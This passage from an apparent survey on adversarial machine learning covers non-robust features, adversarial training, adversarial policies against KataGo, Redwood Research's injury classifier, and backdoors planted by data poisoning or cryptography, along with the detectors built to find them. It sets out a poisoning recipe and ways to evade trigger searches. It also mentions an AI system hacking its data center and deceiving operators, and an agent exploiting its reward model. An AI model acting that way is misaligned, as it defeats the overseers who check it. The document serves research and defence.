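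Gabriel Goh of OpenAI tested whether robust features had leaked into the relabeled sets. When an attack pushes a dog toward "cat", it may slightly strengthen robust features as well as non-robust ones. If the labels are random, no stronger feature competes with these, and a classifier might learn from them. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten features that he could prove robust. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and he concluded that leaked robust features could explain at least that much of the original experiment's 88%. However, 88% matches the MIT team's ImageNet result, and their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%. The leak may therefore account for more than a third of the CIFAR-10 accuracy, although guessing alone would give 10%. With the fixed wrong classes, Goh's classifier scored only 6.81%, worse than guessing. He found no leak there and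 thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI, built adversarial examples without useful patterns. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and searched for image changes that fooled a target network while the other ten kept giving the right answer. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel, these changes fooled the target 98.6% of the time but gave the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For an ordinary attack, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

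Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment, using the next class on the list as the wrong one. Trained on his new examples, the second network labeled only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It gave the next class on the list for 75.9% of them, because it had learned the visible shapes.

When he repeated the experiment with ordinary attacks that limited the change to each pixel, the second network gave the correct label to 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the next class to 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible shapes than from the faint patterns. When the attacks limited the total change to the image instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it had learned more from the faint patterns. The MIT team had reported that their classifiers favored the faint patterns, but this preference seems to depend on the attack.

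Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no hidden patterns. He made all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple rule could classify the images correctly even after changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a network on 10,000 of them until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 could then reverse its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training early, the network was robust.

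Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that fixing the bugs would not eliminate all adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Nakkiran did not dispute this. Both sides accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, that others contain useful patterns, and that standard attacks tend to find the ones with useful patterns.

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second classifier was simply copying the first through the labels, a process called distillation. The MIT team agreed that it copied the first classifier's features, but pointed out that those features would not help it label real photographs unless they also predicted the correct labels for those photographs.

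Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks objected more broadly that the result was a special case of a familiar problem with distribution shift, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. For example, networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand classes using photographs that look plain gray to people because they have been filtered to leave only fine detail. Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial training merely replaces some superficial cues with others. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They wanted researchers to stop concentrating on small perturbations and build harder, more varied tests.

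Gilmer had already worked with Nic Ford, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk on a paper earlier in 2019 arguing that adversarial examples follow naturally from errors in random noise. The geometry is simple if the boundary between two classes is flat. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes an error with probability μ. The nearest error is then at a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

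where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the spheres experiment. The noise itself typically has a length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image and an error rate of 1%, these distances are about 2.3σ and 55σ. The nearest error is therefore some 24 times closer than the noisy images that reveal it, and a classifier could have such errors without being unusually bad at handling noise.

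Ilyas and colleagues accepted this connection but thought it left open why classifiers make errors in noise. Their own explanation was that noise should disrupt non-robust features more than robust ones. They agreed with Gilmer and Hendrycks that models should withstand many other kinds of change, but wrote that "the focus of our work is human-alignment". They were asking whether a model relies on patterns that people can perceive, which is a narrower question than whether an AI system pursues what its designers intend.

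### How people respond to adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which changes count as small and which patterns count as meaningful. But people may share some of the networks' vulnerability to them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people altered images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The team, which included Goodfellow, had designed the changes to fool ten networks at once and had given each network an extra first layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does.

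Any visible change might make an image harder to recognize, so Elsayed and colleagues included a condition in which they turned the added pattern upside down before applying it. In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane altered toward "dog". This tested whether the pattern could steer a person's answer instead of only making the image harder to recognize. Patterns that fooled many networks did influence people's choices.

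The changes altered each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit, or by up to 40 when neither answer was right. At 32 steps, people with unlimited time could still recognize the original object. In later experiments, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo let people view images for up to 0.8 seconds and created the changes by attacking adversarially trained networks. Changes with a total distance of 30 altered people's answers, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

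People can also sometimes predict how a machine will label an image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels computers had given to adversarial images and scored well above chance on most of them.

This evidence makes the gap between human and machine perception look smaller than the 2019 paper's title implies. It also complicates using human judgment as the standard for a reward, because a strong enough search might find cases where people misjudge what they see.

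### Newer explanations

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists non-robust features alongside high-dimensional geometry, local linearity and several properties of a network's weights, then proposes another cause.

A newer explanation, from Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), combines parts of both positions from 2019. It starts from superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions by letting them overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features together. If 40 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the target rises by 0.4.

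Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that packed up to 100 features into 20 dimensions. They found that networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that adversarial training discards non-robust features because they cause most of the loss under attack. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly.

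If they are right, the overlap is a flaw in how the network stores information, but attacks that exploit it activate features that are useful on real images. A second network could therefore learn from the relabeled images even if the overlap caused the first network's error. The relabeling result would then be weaker evidence that adversarial examples come from the data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, returned to a geometric explanation. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient to sample images that a network assigned to that class with more than 90% confidence. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, these images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class varied in about 20 or fewer. A set that extends in so many dimensions comes close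 to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions were more robust.

The team tried the same thing with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and found that the set of images it matched to a string of random letters was about as large as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues called adversarial examples a warm-up problem for alignment and a cautionary tale, since aligned behavior also has to hold over an enormous range of inputs. But they compared everything a machine would accept with natural photographs, not with everything a person would accept. People can still recognize a cat after faint noise has altered every pixel, so these figures probably overstate the gap between machines and people.

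Non-robust features can also cause mistakes without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test photographs on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary networks' mistakes to non-robust features.

### From perception to goals

If adversarial examples were all bugs like Nakkiran's, developers could check a reward model with a second, independently trained one. Nakkiran's examples transferred between models less than 2% of the time, so the first model's errors would seldom appear in the second. Better training might also remove many of the bugs. If adversarial examples instead came from features that models share, the check would be much weaker, since the ordinary attacks in Nakkiran's tests transferred 52% to 82% of the time. More capable models might also be better at finding patterns that people miss, and designers would have to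 specify which patterns a model may use. In either case, an agent trained against both reward models could search for errors they share.

Gilmer and Hendrycks's position implies less about alignment in particular. On their view, developers should expect trouble wherever conditions differ from those in training, and should test widely. Such testing is harder for an agent that maximizes a learned reward, because the agent may seek out unusual situations that no one thought to test.

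The evidence for useful hidden features gives the most support to OpenAI's 2017 argument. A classifier can do exactly what its training rewards and score well on new photographs while relying on features its designers did not intend. High scores on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the intended concept, whether that concept is "cat" or "good outcome".

The inference from errors in perception to harmful goals is much weaker. An image classifier doesn't pursue anything. An agent could recognize every object correctly and still pursue a harmful objective, or have the right objective and misread a scene, so eliminating adversarial examples would not remove the danger of harmful objectives. Ilyas and colleagues proved a "misalignment" between measures of distance, and Salvatore and colleagues measured one between sets of images. Neither is evidence that a system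 has acquired a purpose of its own.

The connection is closest when a learned model supplies the agent's goal, because the agent is then that model's adversary, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues noted in slides for a talk. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that when a system learns from another model's feedback, ordinary gradient descent may be enough to find and exploit that model's errors.

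How easily an agent could exploit adversarial examples depends on what it controls. An attacker can set every pixel, but a robot can only act on the world and may have no way to produce a faint pattern in its camera image. A language model has more freedom because it writes every word that the reward model scores. Goodfellow recognized in 2017 that small pixel changes were "not the real problem" and proposed that alignment researchers study the inputs a reward-maximizing agent would reach.

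## Adversarial training and the adversary as a tool

While researchers disagreed about what adversarial examples showed, many of them were already using adversaries to build better models. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, a set of workshop slides by Goodfellow (2017), lists board games, spam filtering and pairs of competing neural networks as adversarial situations, though only the spammer is a threat to anyone. In ordinary training, the solution is a minimum, the lowest error the weights can reach. When two sides compete, each side's best choice depends on the other's, so the solution is an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own choice alone.

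### Two networks in competition

The competing networks came from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, and their purpose was to produce realistic data such as images. One network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The other, the discriminator D, looks at an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training data. With x for a real image, they play the game

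min over G, max over D, of E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The discriminator is trained to give real images high probabilities and generated images low ones, and the generator is trained to make the discriminator wrong. Training alternates between them, improving the discriminator slightly and then using its gradient to improve the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game ends with the generator reproducing the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputting ½ for every image.

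The two networks have to improve together. If the generator trains for too long against a fixed discriminator, it may turn many different random inputs into the same image. The 2014 paper listed this as a practical disadvantage of the method and did not connect it to safety, although an agent that exploits a fixed reward model is in a similar position.

### The min-max objective

By 2017 researchers often added adversarial examples to a classifier's training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this practice a precise objective:

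min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every δ that changes each pixel value by at most ε. L is the loss, which is used in place of the error because it has a useful gradient. It grows as the network gives the correct label y a lower probability. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer solves the outer one. If training could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed change would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues traced objectives of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

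For the CIFAR-10 photographs, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Attack a batch of training images with projected gradient descent, taking seven steps of 2 brightness levels and projecting every pixel value back to within 8 levels of the original after each step.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.
3. Take the next batch and attack the updated network from the beginning.

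The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, even though new weights may make a different image the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions if the attack has found the image with the highest loss. Neither condition holds in practice, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images with nearly equal losses, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find images with much higher losses.

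Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations per update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation, or about 41 times as much for handwritten digits, where the attack took 40 steps. The networks also have to be larger, because small ones trained against the strong attack learned only to assign every image to the same class. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network ten times wider than the standard design labeled 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack was 45.8%.

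Mądry and colleagues called that last figure "far from satisfactory", but also wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited others to attack their models. The next year, the CIFAR-10 network was the stronger of the two defenses that held up in Athalye and colleagues' survey, while most others failed.

The objective covers only the changes in S, and Gilmer and colleagues defeated the digit network by altering backgrounds and drawing lines, changes that S did not include. Like the usual robustness score, the objective also averages over randomly chosen images and assumes that an altered image keeps its original label.

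Training a network against a weak attack can leave it vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step fast gradient sign attack with large changes to the images, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of images that this attack produces but had no resistance to the many-step attack.

### People as adversaries

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so researchers cannot assume that an altered sentence keeps its old label, as they can with a slightly brightened image. Many language researchers therefore asked people to write adversarial examples and had others check them.

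Adversarial NLI, a dataset from 2019, tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Writers received a passage and one of these answers, and tried to write a statement that fit the answer but led the model to choose a different one. The researchers then used these examples to train a stronger model and had people try to fool that one, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, a web platform from 2021, offers this kind of data collection for several language tasks.

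Researchers learn little from a fixed test once models score near the top. People who write new examples against the latest model can keep the test difficult, and the mistakes they find become training data. Human writers also find errors that no formula for allowed changes would include. But their work is expensive, an example that fools one model may be easy for another, and each round becomes a fixed test as soon as it is published. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* that most of these projects also chose tasks hard enough for the models that people could easily find mistakes.

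The writers were paid to find a reading-comprehension model's weaknesses so that researchers could measure and reduce them, which did not require believing that anyone would attack the model.

### Searching for dangerous failures

Other projects used adversaries to look for rare, serious failures. If a self-driving car must crash less than once in 100 million miles, ordinary testing needs at least 100 million miles to show that it does. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, proposed training a network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent will fail. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide examples, so the network learned from earlier stages of training, when failures were common. The search then sampled many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. For a simulated car, finding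 a crash took a median of 5 runs, compared with 1,000 when the starts were random. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet, finding a fall took 33 runs instead of 110,000. The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, and 300,000 random test runs would still have a 6.5% chance of including no falls.

Uesato and colleagues cited the criticism of small-perturbation attacks, and their method avoids it. The adversary could choose only from tracks and postures that the agent would meet anyway, so every failure it found could have occurred by chance. By giving less weight to the starting conditions that the search favored, they could also estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. For the humanoid, estimating this rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence took 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to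 its earlier failures.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained an adversarial policy (a rule by which an agent chooses its actions) to control one of two simulated humanoid robots in games such as one where a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversary could affect the runner's observations only by moving. It trained against a fixed runner for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, and learned to fall to the ground in a contorted position. It won 86% of games without standing up, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against it, although hiding a normal blocker made the runner lose more often. Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so a strange opponent alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

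This attack is more realistic than one that changes pixels directly, because pedestrians and other drivers can also affect what a self-driving car sees by how they move. The runner had trained against opponents that were also learning, which was supposed to make it robust. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary, which tripped the runner by lying on the ground and won at least as often as the first had. The further training had still removed the runner's confusion and forced the new adversary to use physical contact.

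Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, chose a task with a catastrophe that they could define and people could recognize. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote continuations with injuries that the classifier accepted, a language model paraphrased them, and the team trained the classifier on the results. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. Adversarial training raised the average time they needed to find a new mistake from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On 100,033 ordinary samples, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, the same number as before adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much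 of this reliability to a very strict threshold, which also made the classifier reject about a quarter of harmless continuations.

Four months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* gave a harsher account. The team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they "fell well short of that target". After about 40 minutes with the tool, one team member wrote a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of its attackers' text, much as Mądry's networks had learned the one-step attack. The team also regretted the tone of their first announcement, which they thought was too positive.

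### The attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The strongest publicly available program in 2022 was KataGo, which learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and its training used 14% as much computation as KataGo's. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. KataGo typically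 estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it lost the ring.

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, so it beat KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness. The weakness was simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to exploit it by studying the adversary's games. He then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help, and he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of none who had exploited this flaw.

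KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for longer, and it used a slightly different form of the ring attack to win 47% of games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

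Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense again along with two others. By the end of 2023, KataGo's training on ring positions had at least doubled, but a new adversary beat it in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The adversary used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

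For their next defense, they had KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other. The resulting program resisted the original attack, but a variant of that attack, found with 26% as much computation as the program's training had used, beat it 90% of the time. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind language models, and another new adversary defeated that. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, notes that the new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. As in Redwood's experiment, the defenses made attacks harder to find but did not remove the weakness.

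### Whether capability brings robustness

Several of the KataGo researchers worked at FAR AI, an AI safety nonprofit founded in 2022. In March 2023, FAR AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that the safety community had often expected AI systems to become adversarially robust naturally as they grew more capable and general. This is surprising because the community took the security argument seriously, and especially because many alignment proposals fail if a system can exploit the helper models that train or check it.

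FAR AI rated that danger highest for methods in which a system learns from another model's scores, and lower for imitating human demonstrations, where the system has little to gain by fooling anyone.

Go was a demanding test of the expectation that great skill makes a system robust. Go programs are built to withstand an opponent, and an idealized form of self-play provably arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If great skill made any system robust, it should have made KataGo robust. FAR AI also drew a different kind of evidence from image classifiers. In 2022 a leading defense with mathematical guarantees labeled 84% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, a level that undefended models had reached four years earlier.

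But greater capability does make systems somewhat more robust. FAR AI acknowledged that classifiers become more robust when they first train on large amounts of other data, and that present systems may be vulnerable because they are less competent than they look. KataGo also became harder to beat as it searched more, but reducing its losses from 97% to 72% of games took about 2,400 times as much search. FAR AI put the chance of solving robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, only afterward at 45%, and never at 35%. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These are one group's subjective estimates, and the evidence from Go may not carry over to more general systems.

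### Using the tool without accepting the threat

Most researchers who adopted adversarial methods could ignore this argument. A generator needs a discriminator even if nobody is forging images, and a reading test improves when people try to break it. KataGo's developers had an ordinary reason to train on the ring positions, since they wanted the program to handle them without playing worse in normal games. Mądry and colleagues did write about security, but their attacker was an outsider who could change pixels only within a set limit.

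Using an adversary as a tool did mean accepting one part of Yudkowsky's case, that a directed search finds failures that random testing misses. Uesato and colleagues measured that difference and based their method on it, with car crashes as their main example. Most of the researchers who connected such failures to powerful future AI already worked on safety, such as those at Redwood Research and FAR AI. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar connection in 2016, when they proposed a reward agent that looks for counterexamples.

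Redwood Research also doubted that its experiment had tested the right kind of failure. The classifier missed injuries because it did not understand the text, and a larger model might have caught them. The team worried most about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system breaking into the data center that runs it and feeding its operators false information. The team found this hopeful, since a capable system could simply not do such a thing. But the need for skill also makes such acts harder to find in advance with a method like Uesato and colleagues', because earlier, weaker versions of the system could not have carried them out and would provide no failures to learn from.

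## Backdoored networks as a model of hidden goals

Redwood Research worried most about an AI system that understands its task and does harm anyway. In 2022 researchers had no confirmed example of such a system. But they could build networks that misbehave under one known condition and otherwise work normally, as security researchers had done for years. Researchers call the hidden behavior a backdoor or trojan, and they call the condition that activates it a trigger.

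### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training a large network is expensive, so many people pay a cloud service to do it or download a network that a stranger has trained. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered what a dishonest trainer could do to such a customer. The customer chooses the network's design and tests the trained network on private images, so the trainer must return weights that pass this test and also respond to a trigger.

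Their method, called data poisoning, has three steps:

1. Copy some of the training images and add the trigger, such as a small sticker, to each copy.
2. Give the copies the label that the attacker wants.
3. Train the network on the original images and the copies together.

Training adjusts the weights to fit both the true labels and the false ones, which appear only on images with the trigger. The customer's test images don't contain the trigger, so the test score stays normal.

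On handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of an image was enough to trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. In every case, the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's answer for at least 99.9% of the digits with the bright pixel.

They then poisoned a system that finds and classifies US street signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The attack was supposed to make the system read stop signs as speed limit signs.

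| Sticker used in training | Accuracy on all ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked outdoors. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They made sure no cars were around and took the note down afterward.)

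The overall accuracy would not have alarmed a customer. But accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points, so a customer who checked each class separately, and had a network without the backdoor for comparison, might have noticed the drop.

The backdoor partly survived retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network for US signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it labeled 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, slightly more than a network without the backdoor did. With the sticker on the signs, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. They had found groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker. After they made the inputs to these neurons 20 times stronger and repeated the retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

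Gilmer and colleagues' objection to stop sign attacks also applies to backdoors, since a vandal can still knock the sign over. But a dishonest trainer can choose any trigger and use it on every sign, without computing a gradient for each image. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognize features of an image and respond to them.

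### Searching for a small trigger

A customer who has the network but doesn't know the trigger can search for one. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed a search based on the trigger's size. In a backdoored network, a patch covering 1% of the image may be enough to turn any picture into the attacker's target class. In a clean network, forcing every picture into one class usually takes a much larger patch. For each class t, the method therefore looks for the smallest patch that works, by solving

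min over m and Δ of E[ L( f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t ) ] + λ × |m|

Here Δ holds the colors of the patch, and the mask m sets how much the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). L is the loss of the network f when the target label is t. The last term penalizes large patches, and the search adjusts λ so that the patch still works on more than 99% of clean images.

The method then compares the patches for all the classes and gives each an anomaly score:

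distance from the median size / (1.4826 × median of all such distances)

A patch that is much smaller than the others and scores above 2 suggests a backdoor. Suppose nine digits need patches of 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100 pixels, and the tenth needs only 15. The median size is 77.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, so the 15-pixel patch scores about 3.4. The 60-pixel patch scores 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, and the most suspicious class in each scored above 3, while no class in the corresponding clean networks reached 2. For handwritten digits, the attacker's trigger was a square of 16 pixels, and the search found a patch of about 12 in the same corner. For two face recognition networks that other researchers had backdoored by a different method, it found patches in the wrong place that were 6 and 11 times smaller than the real triggers. A search can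 therefore reveal a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger. The search also wrongly flagged 23 classes, along with the one the attacker had targeted, in a network that recognized 1,283 people.

The method assumes that the attacker chose a small patch that works on any image. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that it failed even on some small triggers, because the reconstructed patches were scattered and too large. An attacker who knows about the search can also evade it by spreading a faint pattern over the whole image, much as the attackers in Carlini's work adapted to each defense.

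### TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced a program on backdoors called TrojAI in February 2019. Government agencies often use models that others trained, without access to the training data, so TrojAI focused on inspecting finished models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard for backdoor detectors. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to include removing backdoors.

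*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. The first is to look for statistical oddities in a network's weights. This is fast and works best on small networks when the inspector has other networks for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint. The second is to search for the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. This takes far more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the program's contests. Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and no team found a way to remove a backdoor and be certain that nothing remained. Reese and colleagues considered large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

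The Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS machine learning conference, focused on backdoors that someone had tried to hide. Its organizers, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), describe the contest and its results in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on risks from advanced AI, provided the prizes. On the contest's website, the organizers asked how hard it is to detect "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden". Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

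To make the backdoors hard to find, Mazeika and colleagues added them to clean networks while penalizing differences from clean ones. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Best existing method | Winning entry |
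|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the class that the trigger produces | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect backdoors made with a contestant's hiding method | 60.3% | 100% |

Other contestants tried to hide backdoors in digit classifiers. The best of them reduced the detectors' score to about 50%, compared with 94.1% for standard backdoors. Mazeika and colleagues then used one of the three best hiding methods to make new networks for a final round, and the winning detectors identified all of them. The team concluded that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may not evade the next one. Similarly, researchers who defended image classifiers had wrongly taken success against known attacks as evidence of security.

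The winner of the main detection contest fitted a simple model to basic statistics of each layer's weights. This approach needs labeled examples, and the organizers had supplied 1,000 networks for training. The near-perfect scores therefore show that contestants could recognize the kinds of backdoor they had already seen. The much lower scores for locating the trigger better indicate how well contestants understood what the networks had learned.

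### Backdoors protected by cryptography

A few months before the contest, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

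One theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier, but its guarantee holds only against inspectors who submit inputs and read the answers without seeing the weights. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. If forging signatures is infeasible, no efficient algorithm available to these inspectors can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. Even an inspector who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one.

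Another theorem covers inspectors who can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions.

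This result is a problem for work on adversarial examples. If a training method made classifiers perfectly robust but could be backdoored in this way, a dishonest trainer could produce a classifier that had an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the theorem about full inspection for random Fourier features, and a similar result, under a different assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer. Both methods are much simpler than the training of modern deep networks. An undetectable backdoor can still sometimes be disabled. A customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them correctly, though this takes substantial extra work and doesn't help when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. Adding random noise to every input can also disrupt the backdoor,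 but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A little extra training is less reliable, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

Kaneko (2026) later proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned labels cannot give an attacker this kind of protection. If training on poisoned examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure must have learned from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but resisted reconstruction. The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and getting them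 may be the hardest part of the defense.

### The comparison with a hidden goal

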